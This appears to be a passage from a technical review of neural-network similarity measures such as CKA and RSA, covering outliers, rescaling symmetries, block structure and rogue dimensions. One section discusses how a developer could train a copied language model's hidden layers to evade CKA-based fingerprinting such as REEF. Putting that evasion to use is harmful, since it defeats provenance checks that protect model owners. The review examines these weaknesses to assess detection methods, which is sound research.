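Davari and colleagues examined the network whose layers had all become similar by plotting its last hidden layer along the first two principal components. Before the extra training, the ten classes lay in overlapping clusters around the centre. Afterwards, some images from one class lay far from the centre in a single direction. This is a subset translation, although no term in the loss specified one.

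Moving the same group of images in two layers raises the score between them, as a shared outlier does, but the group has to move a much shorter distance. Suppose two unrelated layers each have a participation ratio of 25, and half of one CIFAR-10 class, or 5% of all the images, moves in a new direction in both. The score between the layers is then roughly $t^2/(1+t^2)$ with $t=(c/c_0)^2$, where $c_0$ is defined as before and is about 2 norms here. The score starts near 0 and reaches 0.5 at 2 norms and 0.94 at 4 norms. The published plot covers only one layer, so it is an inference that the same images also moved in the earlier layers.

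### Did the network still compute the same thing?

Classifiers with similar accuracy can make very different predictions. Two classifiers with accuracies of 85.9 and 85.4 per cent could disagree on almost 29 per cent of the test images.

The distillation loss makes large disagreement less likely, but it constrains the outputs only loosely. Davari and colleagues set its temperature to 0.2. By the usual definition, the outputs are divided by the temperature before being converted to probabilities, so this setting makes the gaps between classes five times larger and gives nearly all the probability to the top class. The loss then mostly rewards predicting the same label rather than matching the output values. When they replaced distillation with an ordinary loss on the correct labels, which does not use the original network's outputs, the accuracies were almost the same (85.4 to 85.6 per cent).

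The experiment therefore shows that networks with high accuracy can have very different maps, but not that networks computing exactly the same function can. The extra training lasted 30 passes over the data and could have changed how the network processes images at every layer, in which case the new scores may be right. To test this, one could remove the displaced direction from each layer and check whether the old map returns and the predictions stay the same.

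Braun and colleagues avoid this problem by changing a network's similarity pattern without changing its outputs, but they used a much smaller network with one hidden layer.

More recent work shows that training against CKA can change what a network learns. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained groups of networks one after another and penalised each new network for having a high CKA with an earlier one, so that they would learn different features. Yunis trained the networks to classify small versions of ImageNet photographs, then fitted a linear classifier to the group's combined activations on a different dataset, CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 35.7 per cent with the penalty and 29.8 per cent for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The lower CKA scores came with more useful information for the new task, which just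 moving the representations of a few images would not provide.

The penalty brought no such benefit in language models. Yunis trained small models on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. The average prediction loss was 7.69 with the penalty and 7.68 without it, and four variants of the penalty did no better. Yunis considered that the models may have found a trivial way to lower the score. Each comparison used only 64 text sequences, while the representation of each sequence had 196,608 numbers, which gave the models many ways to rearrange information without learning anything new.

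### Models of unknown origin

Ordinary training does not include a penalty on CKA, so deliberate manipulation is unlikely to explain scores between networks that researchers trained themselves. Manipulation matters more when someone else trained the model, as Davari and colleagues warn. In disputes over copied language models, for example, the suspected developer controls the training and may want a low score.

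CKA already serves as evidence in such disputes. In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed identifying copies by giving both models the same 200 questions and answers and computing linear CKA between their hidden activations. At the 18th layer, models derived from Llama-2-7B averaged 0.997 with it, while unrelated models averaged 0.222. A version of Llama-2-7B that another developer had trained on 700 billion more tokens (pieces of text) still scored 0.996. A copier can't hide the match by reordering units or rescaling a whole layer, because neither changes CKA.

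Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a developer could train a copy to escape detection, and concluded that this kind of evasion fails. They fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters and penalized its CKA with the original. The similarity did not fall when they combined the penalty with an ordinary language task. With the penalty alone, the model lost its ability to write and repeated the same word.

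The test does not support such a broad conclusion, because the penalty applied to the models' outputs, whereas the detection method compares hidden layers. Forcing a model's outputs away from the original's is likely to damage its abilities. The image experiments changed the hidden layers while keeping accuracy nearly constant. Zhang and colleagues did not test that approach on a language model.

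Later methods leave the same gap. *AttnDiff* (2026) applies linear CKA to features of a model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. It proves that the score stays close to 1 if the centred kernel matrices change little. The proof doesn't cover large changes to these matrices, which someone who wants a low score would try to make.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, tested a deliberate attack, but only on their own method, which does not use CKA. The attack greatly lowered the similarity on inputs the attacker knew, but the score on the model owner's private inputs stayed above the detection threshold. Secret inputs might also help protect CKA-based methods, though the altered image networks kept their new maps on tissue images not used in training. It is not yet known whether CKA-based identification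 can withstand an attack on the hidden layers.

### Errors without any manipulation

CKA-based identification also makes mistakes when nobody is trying to evade it. Tang and colleagues tested REEF on 56 models from seven families. Pairs from different families had an average score of 0.728, compared with 0.889 for related pairs. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, REEF flagged all 672 unrelated pairs as related. Two later CKA-based methods, CREF and AttnDiff, correctly identified only 2.1 and 28.6 per cent of these pairs as unrelated.

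Ordinary CKA is biased upward when inputs are few, which is part of the problem. With 200 inputs, as in REEF, two unrelated random representations with 8,192 units scored 0.976 in a simulation by Tang and colleagues. Debiasing removed this effect but did not solve the identification problem. In a smaller comparison of 14 models, unrelated pairs still averaged 0.646 and related pairs 0.801. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B was slightly more similar to an unrelated model (0.685) than to its instruction-tuned version (0.674).

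Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, found similarity scores that were too high for unrelated models and too low for related ones. ChatGLM2-6B and Llama-3-8B, which have different origins, scored 0.91. Mistral-7B and Solar-10.7B scored only 0.32, although Solar's developers built it from Mistral's weights by adding layers and training it further. One model and a heavily pruned copy of it scored close to zero.

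Results can also differ between implementations of the same method. Zhang and colleagues reported a score of 0.97 between Llama-2-7B and a smaller, fine-tuned model made from it, but Tang and colleagues got 0.42 when they repeated the comparison. With a cut-off of 0.5, the smaller model would count as a copy under the first score but not the second.

The scores are more useful for ranking possible sources than for judging a single pair. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reproduced REEF on 34 models and ranked the candidate sources for 22 suspect models by their CKA scores. The true source came first in 15 cases and in the top three in 21. Ranking avoids a fixed cut-off, but it still puts some model first when the true source isn't among the candidates. It also doesn't protect against a developer who has trained the hidden layers to look different.

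## How much can similarity scores vary between networks that compute exactly the same function?

Training a network towards a chosen similarity pattern may change how it works, so its new similarity scores could reflect a real change in the network. Copying units avoids this ambiguity because it changes the scores without changing any output.

Two hypothetical networks process the same four photographs of cats and dogs as before, and both encode species and colour in their hidden layers. At their original scale, the two features are orthogonal and equally large. One network has ten copies of the species unit and one colour unit, while the other has one species unit and ten copies of the colour unit. Each copy has a tenth of the original unit's outgoing weights, so the ten copies together contribute as much as the original unit would. The two networks therefore give the same output for every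 possible input.

A kernel matrix is a sum of contributions, one from each unit. Species therefore counts ten times as much as colour in one network and a tenth as much in the other, and linear CKA is

$$\frac{10\cdot 1+1\cdot 10}{10^2+1^2}=\frac{20}{101}\approx 0.20$$

With $m$ copies instead of ten, linear CKA is $2m/(m^2+1)$ and NBS is $2\sqrt m/(m+1)$. The table uses the same versions of RSA and the nearest-neighbour score as the first table for the cats and dogs.

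| Score between the two networks | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| NBS | 1 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| RSA | 1 | −0.34 | −0.48 |
| Nearest-neighbour score | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear predictivity, either direction | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The nearest-neighbour score barely changed in response to a distant outlier, but it falls below 1 here because the black cat's closest neighbour is the white cat in the species-heavy network and the black dog in the colour-heavy one. Only linear predictivity stays at 1, because a regression can give each of ten copies a tenth of the weight.

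In a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), rescaling has the same effect without any extra units. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units with uncorrelated activations of equal variance. We make two copies of the network, and in each copy we multiply the incoming weights and bias of a different unit by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten. The copies have identical outputs and 998 identical units, but their linear CKA is 0.11, while their NBS is 0.93.

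The exact lower limit on linear CKA between two rescaled copies of a layer is the smallest squared correlation between any two of the layer's units. Scaling up one unit far enough makes a copy's kernel matrix almost a multiple of that unit's contribution, so scaling up a different unit of the least similar pair in each copy brings the score close to this limit. No mixture of contributions can score lower than that pair. If any two units have uncorrelated activations, rescaling can bring the score arbitrarily close to 0.

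Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, distinguish networks whose function is preserved only by reordering and positively rescaling neurons from networks of the same architecture that also allow less obvious changes. Both kinds can be rescaled, so their CKA scores can change even when their function doesn't.

### Every solution of a linear network

Braun and colleagues worked out the full range of possible hidden layers for two-layer linear networks, which have no activation function. Such a network turns an input $x$ into hidden activations $W_1x$, and then into outputs $W_2W_1x$. Any invertible matrix $Q$ gives a new pair of weight matrices:

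$$W_1\to QW_1,\qquad W_2\to W_2Q^{-1}$$

The two changes cancel in the product $W_2W_1$, so every output stays the same. Before centring, the kernel matrix entry for inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ becomes $x_i^\top W_1^\top Q^\top Q\,W_1x_j$. If $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix, so the entry does not change. Other choices of $Q$ stretch some hidden directions and shrink others, as copying did with species and colour.

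This change cannot produce every solution, because it cannot add dimensions to the hidden layer. Inputs often vary in directions irrelevant to the task, and a hidden layer can also represent this variation, as long as the output weights on it are zero or its effects on the output cancel out. Braun and colleagues derived a formula that covers all these solutions and divided them into four types.

| Type of solution | What it minimises among weights that solve the task | Kernel matrix |
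|---|---|---|
| General | nothing further | nearly arbitrary |
| Least-squares | the size of the overall map $W_2W_1$ | nearly arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | squared hidden activations plus squared output weights | unique |
| Minimum weight norm | squared weights of both layers | unique |

General solutions give the same outputs on the training inputs but may differ on new ones. Least-squares solutions for a task all compute the same function on every input, yet their hidden-layer representations of the training data can vary as much as those of general solutions. This variation therefore does not come from small differences in function.

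Braun and colleagues used a task with 16 items arranged in a hierarchy, in which a pea, for example, counts as alive, as a plant and as a vegetable. They found an optimal solution whose table of hidden activations looks like an elephant when drawn as an image. Its kernel matrix has a clear pattern that is unrelated to the hierarchy. In the solution with the minimum representation norm, items that are closer in the hierarchy have more similar representations. In the solution with the minimum weight norm, the representations reflect both the hierarchy and similarities between the input vectors.

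The copied units show why a minimum norm removes the freedom. Suppose $m$ copies of a ReLU unit each have incoming weights of length $w$ and outgoing weights of length $a$. Their joint effect on the output fixes the product $mwa$, which we can call $p$. The sum of their squared weights is

$$m(w^2+a^2)\ \ge\ 2mwa=2p$$

and it reaches this minimum only when $w=a$. In that case $mw^2=p$. Since $mw^2$ is also the weight that the copies' shared feature has in the kernel matrix, this weight depends only on how strongly the output uses the feature, and not on the number of copies. If the species-heavy and colour-heavy networks use both features equally strongly, their minimum-norm versions have a linear CKA of 1.

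### What the scores track when the function is known

Braun and colleagues then took random walks through the solutions of small regression tasks and compared the hidden layers of networks along the way, including pairs that computed the same function and pairs that didn't.

RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably in comparisons that involved a least-squares solution, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Scores between minimum-norm solutions stayed constant. However, a network with the minimum weight norm and one with the minimum representation norm scored below 1 even when they computed the same function, because minimizing the two norms leads to different kernel matrices.

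Linear predictivity was slightly higher on average when the functions matched, but the types of solution mattered more. When the functions differed, least-squares solutions were the best predictors and minimum-weight-norm solutions the worst. The small size of the task explains much of this, since the networks had two outputs and only four training inputs. A least-squares layer can span all four dimensions of the dataset, in which case a regression from it can fit any target almost perfectly. A minimum-norm layer spans at most two. The experiment shows that predictivity can reflect the number of dimensions in the source, but it gives little evidence of how large the effect is with thousands of inputs.

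The random walks are also relevant to the puzzle of why the brain's responses to the same stimulus often drift over days or weeks while behaviour stays stable. In the simulation, a linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon became inaccurate, although the network's outputs did not change. Such drift therefore does not show that a brain area has started to compute something different.

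For a nonlinear case, Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They started from small weights, and the trained network's kernel matrix had visible blocks for the ten digits. Changes that preserved the network's outputs exactly produced a kernel matrix unrelated to the digits, whereas the two-elephant picture described earlier preserved only the predicted labels.

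### Why noise in the weights removes the freedom

Many different hidden layers can support the same function, so the function alone can't explain why trained networks often have representations that reflect their task. Braun and colleagues examined three possible pressures: generalising to new data, tolerating noisy inputs and tolerating noisy weights.

Neither good generalisation nor robustness to noisy inputs constrains the hidden layer, because both depend only on the product $W_2W_1$. Adding random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each component of the input raises the expected loss by $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\|W_2W_1\|_F^2$. This favours least-squares solutions over other general solutions, but it does not distinguish between least-squares solutions with different hidden layers.

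Noise in the weights does. Add random matrices $\Xi_1$ to $W_1$ and $\Xi_2$ to $W_2$, and the output changes by

$$W_2\Xi_1x+\Xi_2W_1x+\Xi_2\Xi_1x$$

The noise in the incoming weights passes through $W_2$, so it does more damage when the output weights are large. The noise in the output weights multiplies the hidden activations, so it does more damage when those are large. The average size of the last term does not depend on the weights at all. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss over $n$ inputs is

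$$\frac{1}{2n}\left(\|H\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2\right)+\text{constant}$$

where $H$ is the table of hidden activations. This is the quantity that solutions with the minimum representation norm minimise, so they alone are the most robust, and they all have the same kernel matrix.

Tests on eight ReLU networks trained on MNIST gave similar results. Rescaling units, duplicating them or adding idle units with zero outgoing weights made the networks more sensitive to noise in the weights. Duplication increased this sensitivity the least because independent noise in the copies partly averages out. Only changing the input weights in directions that no training image uses made the networks more sensitive to noisy inputs, and this change does not alter the hidden activations for the training images.

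The result gives some reason to expect agreement between networks trained in the usual way. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, which is the quantity that minimum-weight-norm solutions minimise, and gradient descent can favour small norms even without an explicit penalty. Braun and colleagues call this an inductive bias rather than a general principle, and conclude that nobody should assume, without a specific reason, that functional and representational similarity go together.

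### Wider networks have more freedom

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. It considers many changes that preserve a network's function, such as adding groups of units whose effects on the output cancel, and proves that all of them alter the hidden layer through only three operations: adding, duplicating and rescaling features.

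The uncentred kernel matrix therefore has two parts. One is a weighted sum of contributions from features needed to compute the function, and the other comes from features with no net effect on the output. In a ReLU network, rescaling can give each contribution in either part any positive weight.

Theiss and colleagues held a network's function fixed and studied how much its RSA score with a reference, such as a brain recording, could vary. They measured RSA as the correlation between the off-diagonal entries of two tables of inner products. The range of possible scores grows with every increase in network width until it reaches a maximum that does not depend on the function.

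That maximum can be almost the whole scale. If no input is a weighted average of the others, with negative weights allowed, networks that compute the same function can have scores arbitrarily close to 1 and to −1 for any reference. This condition normally holds when the number of inputs is at most one more than the number of input dimensions. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 dimensions, so a typical set of up to 3,073 such images meets this condition. For $n$ inputs, any network can reach the full range if it has at least $n(n-1)/2-1$ more units than the smallest network that computes the function, which is 4,949 extra units for 100 images and 499,499 for 1,000.

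These widths are sufficient but may not be necessary, and far fewer units can change a score substantially. Theiss and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden units on XOR, the task of detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on. The main solutions formed two families that solved the task with different functions, and kernel matrices from opposite families were almost uncorrelated. They then took a solution from one family and added a unit from the other, with an outgoing weight of zero. Duplicating and rescaling this unit moved the kernel matrix close to that of the other family without changing the network's function.

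The same method can make networks with different functions look alike. One can add all the hidden units of a reference network to a second network, set their outgoing weights to zero and scale up their activations until they dominate the kernel matrix. Both RSA and linear CKA between the two networks then approach 1. These high scores reflect information that the layer contains but the network never uses.

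These results show what is possible, but ordinary training isn't designed to search for the extreme cases. Theiss and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights makes the kernel matrix unique again and keeps it the same at any larger width. All six of their main XOR solutions met these conditions.

### Irrelevant activity and different solutions

Neuroscientists often train recurrent neural networks, whose units feed their activity back into the network over time, and use them as hypotheses about how a brain might solve a task. Networks trained on the same task tend to find the same solution, which leaves few hypotheses to compare. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) wanted to find other solutions by penalising a new network for its similarity to an earlier one. They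 first needed a similarity score that the new network could not lower trivially.

CKA is unsuitable because a network can keep the old solution in a few dimensions and fill the rest with strong, irrelevant activity. Qian and Pehlevan modelled that activity as random noise. If the noise is much stronger than the original activity and there are many more noisy units than inputs, linear CKA between the two layers is about

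$$\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)/n}$$

where $\mathrm{PR}(X)$ is the participation ratio of the original layer. For a participation ratio of 25 and 10,000 inputs, this is 0.05. It is lower still with fewer noisy units, about 0.005 with 100 of them. The new layer contains a perfect copy of the old one in both cases.

RSA also falls towards 0 if it correlates the two tables of distances. Qian and Pehlevan wrongly derive the same result for a version that takes the cosine without centring. The limit for that version is the mean of the original squared distances divided by their root mean square, which is about 0.96 for normally distributed activations with 25 equal components. The uncentred cosine stays high because all distances are positive, so this version has the opposite flaw of barely responding to the noise.

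As with a single outlier, linear predictivity depends on the direction of prediction. Predicting the new layer from the old one gives a score near 0, and predicting the old layer from the new one gives exactly 1. A network can lower the second score only if linear regression can no longer recover the old solution from it. Qian and Pehlevan therefore used the second score as their penalty, after first removing the part of the activity that directly drives the output, which any network that solves the task must share.

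Networks of 128 units were trained on three standard tasks. In one, a network receives two noisy signals and a cue, and has to keep a running total of whichever signal the cue selects. All 40 networks trained without the penalty solved this task in the same way. Their activity moved along one of two lines of fixed points, states in which the activity stays put without further input, and the position on the line stored the total. In the networks trained with the penalty, activity oscillated instead. A linear decoder could read the cue accurately from the ordinary networks, but the first alternative network required a nonlinear decoder for similar accuracy.

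Another task required networks to remember an angle during a delay. Ordinary networks stored the angle as a fixed position on a ring. In the first alternative network, the activity kept rotating, and the direction that encoded the angle rotated with it. Dynamical Similarity Analysis, a method that compares how activity evolves over time, also placed the alternative networks far from the ordinary ones on all three tasks.

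These alternatives do not compute exactly the same function as the ordinary networks. They usually did somewhat worse under the conditions used in training, and some did better with strong noise. The low similarity score was correct here because the networks worked differently. A low CKA score alone could not have established that, because padding the old solution with noise also produces a low score. Such padding may also be the sort of trivial workaround that Yunis suspected in language models trained against CKA.

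### Do hard tasks force networks to agree?

The results so far suggest that knowing what function a network computes reveals little about its representations. In *Contravariance Theory*, Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi argue the opposite for networks that solve hard tasks and have no redundant parts. The name comes from an earlier proposal by Yamins and the philosopher Rosa Cao that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it.

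Their first theorem concerns two networks whose weighted inputs to each unit, before the activation function, agree up to a linear map plus a constant shift at two neighbouring layers. Under the theorem's assumptions, the individual units of the earlier layer must then also match, except for their order and, for ReLUs, their scale.

The reason is that a ReLU's output has a kink where its weighted input is zero. Suppose one network has units with weighted inputs $z_1$ and $z_2$, and another has the rotated versions $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$. Before the ReLUs, the two networks agree exactly up to a linear map. Afterwards, the first network's responses have kinks where $z_1$ or $z_2$ is zero, while the second's have kinks where $z_1=-z_2$ or $z_1=z_2$. Since a linear map cannot move a kink, if the next layers also agree up to a linear map, the kinks must have been in the same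 places, so the units must have matched.

This argument covers only units used for the task. A ReLU counts as used if its weighted input is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and its outgoing weights are not all zero. Yamins and Nayebi define the difficulty of a task for a given layer as the smallest number of used units a network of that architecture needs in that layer to solve the task. If a layer has 768 units and the task requires at least 600, at least 78 per cent of the units must match.

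Under stronger assumptions, a second theorem shows that agreement at the final layer alone implies agreement at earlier layers, one after another. Each layer must be minimal, meaning that no unit's contribution is redundant given the others. The weights must also lie outside a set that has zero volume in the space of all possible weights.

For networks that agree only approximately, the guarantee weakens with depth, because each step back through the network can multiply the error by some factor. If the error doubled at each of ten layers, the squared error in the bound would grow about a millionfold. Yamins and Nayebi do not calculate these factors for real architectures, so it is unclear how much the theorem guarantees for a deep network.

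Even when these conditions hold, unequal copies or scales can keep raw RSA and CKA scores low, so Yamins and Nayebi offer two corrections. The first counts each distinct, necessary feature once and weights all features equally. The species-heavy and colour-heavy networks would then score 1, but a feature that barely affects the output would count as much as one that determines it. The second sets each feature's scale by a minimum-norm rule, which retains information about the feature's importance but requires a choice of norm.

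Both corrections require identifying the redundant features, which is much easier with access to a network's weights than with a brain recording. Recording can itself affect RSA much as duplicated units do, if the electrodes sample many neurons with one preference and few with another.

Requiring ReLU networks to be minimal would not make raw CKA reliable, because minimality excludes copies and idle units but allows rescaling. The two networks with 1,000 units could both be minimal and would still have a CKA of 0.11. With softplus, a smooth approximation of the ReLU, the theorem also fixes the scale of each matched unit.

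### Are real networks minimal?

Yamins and Nayebi argue that many trained networks are probably close enough, but they did not measure how close. They note that a layer's width is modest compared with the breadth of what the network learns. A common size of vision transformer, for instance, has 768 dimensions in its main representation and 3,072 units in the hidden layers of its blocks. They also note that larger language models keep improving when data and computing power grow too, which suggests that the added capacity is useful. This evidence is indirect, because an improvement shows that some of the new units help but doesn't rule out redundant units in the layer. Yamins and Nayebi suggest testing this by pruning units, narrowing single layers or retraining networks at restricted widths.

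Theiss and colleagues doubt that task difficulty alone can explain why networks converge. Developers usually build larger models for harder tasks, so harder tasks may not leave less room for different implementations. The two positions are mathematically compatible, since one describes networks with spare units and the other describes networks without them. The dispute is over which description fits real models, and that depends on the share of units in each layer that the task requires.

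The exceptional set has zero volume, but training does not pick weights evenly from all possible values, so it could in principle favour exceptional ones. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it would, but leave the question open. In transformers, the theory predicts that individual units match only inside the attention and feedforward parts of each block. For the running sum that connects the blocks, it predicts agreement only up to a linear map.

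The theory predicts that, among networks that perform a hard task well, linear predictivity will track similarity of behaviour better than raw RSA or CKA. Bo and colleagues found the reverse in 2024, but their collection included many poorly performing networks with random filters, to which the theory does not apply. Yamins and Nayebi leave the test on high-performing networks to future work.

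## Do outliers distort scores in networks that nobody tampered with?

Ordinary training produces outliers large enough to control CKA in both image classifiers and language models. The score between two layers is too high if they share the outliers and too low if they don't. The best-documented example is the block structure, a large square of high scores among a wide network's later layers. Davari and colleagues were able to remove this structure through training.

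### Long runs of layers that look the same

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets of many widths and depths and computed a CKA map for each. ResNets are image classifiers in which each group of layers adds its output to a running sum. The block appeared as the networks became wider or deeper. Narrower networks also developed it when trained on less data, so it depends on a network's capacity relative to its data. It also appeared in networks without the running sum.

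Inside the block, a single principal component accounted for most of the variance, and it was nearly the same component in every layer. Subtracting that component from the activations almost erased the block from the map. The high scores therefore mostly reflect the similarity of the layers' first components.

Small networks that differed only in their random starting weights had similar layers at matching depths. Large networks compared the same way were also somewhat similar outside the block, but the layers inside the block differed greatly from one network to another. At face value, this suggests that each large network learns its own representations.

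### A few images with the same background

In their 2022 follow-up, Nguyen and colleagues plotted where each test image fell along the first component. Most images had small values, but a few formed a separate group with values orders of magnitude larger than the median. In one ResNet-164 trained on CIFAR-10, these dominant datapoints all had blue backgrounds, while in a second ResNet-164 with a different random seed, they had white backgrounds.

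The same kinds of images dominated throughout a network's block. In networks trained on microscope images of lymph node tissue, the dominant images had clear pink backgrounds or large dark spots. Networks without a block had no separate group of extreme images, and the images with the largest values differed from layer to layer.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether these images caused the block by recomputing the maps without them. Removing the 10 per cent of images with the largest values eliminated the block in all three ResNet-164 runs they examined. In one run, removing 1 per cent was enough.

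They also made single-colour images by filling each one with the colour of a photograph's top-left pixel. In the network whose dominant datapoints were blue, solid blue images produced even larger activations than the original photographs, while solid white images produced much smaller ones. The other network showed the opposite pattern, and solid green images had no strong effect on either. The background colour alone was therefore enough to produce the large activations.

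Both studies used debiased CKA, which protects against a lone outlier but not against several inputs that move together. Other kernels gave weaker blocks, and removing the dominant datapoints eliminated these too.

### Why the same images raise one score and lower another

Suppose a share $q$ of the images dominates a layer, and these images all have the same large activations. The first component then shows little except which images are in this group. The group is the same in every layer of the block, so any two of these layers score close to 1, even if they represent the other images very differently.

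A network from another training run has a different dominant group. If the two groups do not overlap, the squared cosine between the two first components is

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^2$$

which is about 0.01 when $q$ is a tenth. Even if the networks had half of their dominant images in common, the score would be only 0.20. In both cases the two networks could represent all the remaining images identically.

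Chance seems to partly determine which images dominate. Nguyen and colleagues followed a ResNet-110 through 300 passes over the training data. The block was visible after the first pass and its outline changed little after the twentieth, but the dominant images kept changing for much longer. CKA between an early version of the network and the final one was therefore low, although both had a block of the same shape.

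### Is the block an artefact?

The large activations are a real property of the network, since a plain blue image can trigger them. Independent evidence also suggests that the layers in a block do little for the task. In 2020, Nguyen and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to each layer's activations. Its accuracy rose steadily from layer to layer in networks without a block, but barely improved inside a block. They also deleted groups of layers from the middle stage of a network with a block, leaving the running sum in place, and test accuracy changed little.

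However, a score near 1 overstates how similar the layers are, because each layer still applies a nonlinear transformation. It is more accurate to say that the layers share one very large feature than that their representations are nearly identical.

Nor does a network need this feature to perform well. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever a layer's first component held more than 20 per cent of its variance. The block disappeared, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly:

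| Training data | Network depth | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 per cent of the images | 56 | 77.8 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 164 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 224 | 74.0 | 75.2 |

Shake-Shake regularisation, which randomly mixes parallel branches of a network during training, also eliminated the block. Smaller batches, pretraining and random changes to the colours of training images each reduced it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such changes may also affect performance in other ways, so the small gains in accuracy do not prove that the block was harmful.

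Networks trained with the penalty, with Shake-Shake or from pretrained weights were also more similar across random seeds. This weakens the 2020 conclusion that large networks have block representations unique to each model, because the dominant images may have been hiding features that the networks shared. The new training methods may instead have made the networks learn more similar features. Comparing the original networks again without either network's dominant images would help distinguish these explanations.

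### Rogue dimensions in language models

In language models, the extreme values often occur in a few fixed units. Each layer represents every token by a list of activations, and researchers often compare two tokens by the cosine between their lists $u$ and $v$. This cosine is a sum with one term per dimension:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) used this sum to measure how much each dimension contributed. They averaged the terms over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia in four models with 768 dimensions each. In two layers of XLNet, one dimension contributed more than 99 per cent of the average cosine. They call such dimensions "rogue dimensions".

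A dimension with a large but constant value would raise every cosine without changing which tokens look most alike. To check for this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dimensions that contributed most and recomputed the cosines. The table gives the share of variance in the original cosines that the new ones explained.

| Model and layer | Share of average cosine from the top dimension | Variance explained without it | Variance explained without the top three |
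|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.763 | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.884 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.663 | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.996 | 0.124 | 0.150 |

Removing one dimension from XLNet's last layer reduced the figure to 0.028. Token similarities computed from the other 767 dimensions were therefore almost unrelated to those computed from all 768.

Timkey and van Schijndel then set one dimension at a time to zero and measured how much the model's predicted word probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominated the cosine had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Rogue dimensions often affected predictions more than ordinary ones did, but not in proportion to their influence on the cosine. Many rogue dimensions responded mainly to full stops or to the first token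 of a text.

*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) found that many newer models have last-layer dimensions that take extreme values for most inputs, and that these dimensions generally help to predict frequent words. The earlier finding that rogue dimensions barely affect behaviour therefore does not hold for language models in general.

### What a rogue dimension does to CKA

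Timkey and van Schijndel's results concern similarity between tokens within one model, not between models. They do not carry over directly to CKA, because CKA centres each dimension first. In XLNet's last layer, for example, one dimension has an average activation of 180, while the others average close to zero. That large average pushes the cosine between any two tokens towards 1. Centring removes the average, so only the dimension's variation across tokens can affect CKA.

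The effect of that variation follows from the formula for linear CKA. Suppose two models each have one rogue dimension and $p$ ordinary ones. The ordinary dimensions have equal variance and no correlation with one another within a model, and the rogue dimension's standard deviation is $r$ times theirs. Let $\kappa$ be the CKA between the two sets of ordinary dimensions, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two rogue dimensions. If the rogue dimensions are unrelated to the ordinary ones, then

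$$\mathrm{CKA}=w\rho^2+(1-w)\kappa,\qquad w=\frac{r^4}{r^4+p}$$

The score is a weighted average, and the rogue dimension's weight grows with the fourth power of its standard deviation. With 2,000 ordinary dimensions, a rogue dimension with a standard deviation only 6.7 times theirs has as much weight as all of them combined. The table assumes that the ordinary dimensions alone would score 0.30.

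| Rogue dimension's relative standard deviation | Its weight in the score | CKA if the rogue dimensions vary together | CKA if they are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The models look nearly identical if both rogue dimensions respond to full stops, and completely different if one responds to full stops and the other to something unrelated. The blue and white backgrounds caused the same two errors in image classifiers.

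### Very large activations in current models

Newer language models also have massive activations, extreme values that occur only for particular tokens, usually the first one. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a common definition, under which a massive activation is larger than 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), which draws mainly on Llama and Qwen models, reports that these values appear only in intermediate layers.

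Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a lower bound on how much such a token dominates the activation matrix of a single text before centring. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's activation vector, and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The first token contributes $M$ to the variation along its own direction, so the matrix's largest component holds at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total variation. If the first of 512 tokens has an activation vector 100 times as long as each of the others, that share is 95 per cent.

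They found this pattern in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. In several of them, the first token's vector became 1,000 to 10,000 times longer in the middle layers. They tested the cause in Llama-3-8B by removing one early contribution to the first token's activations. The token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as those of other tokens, and the activations no longer collapsed towards a single component.

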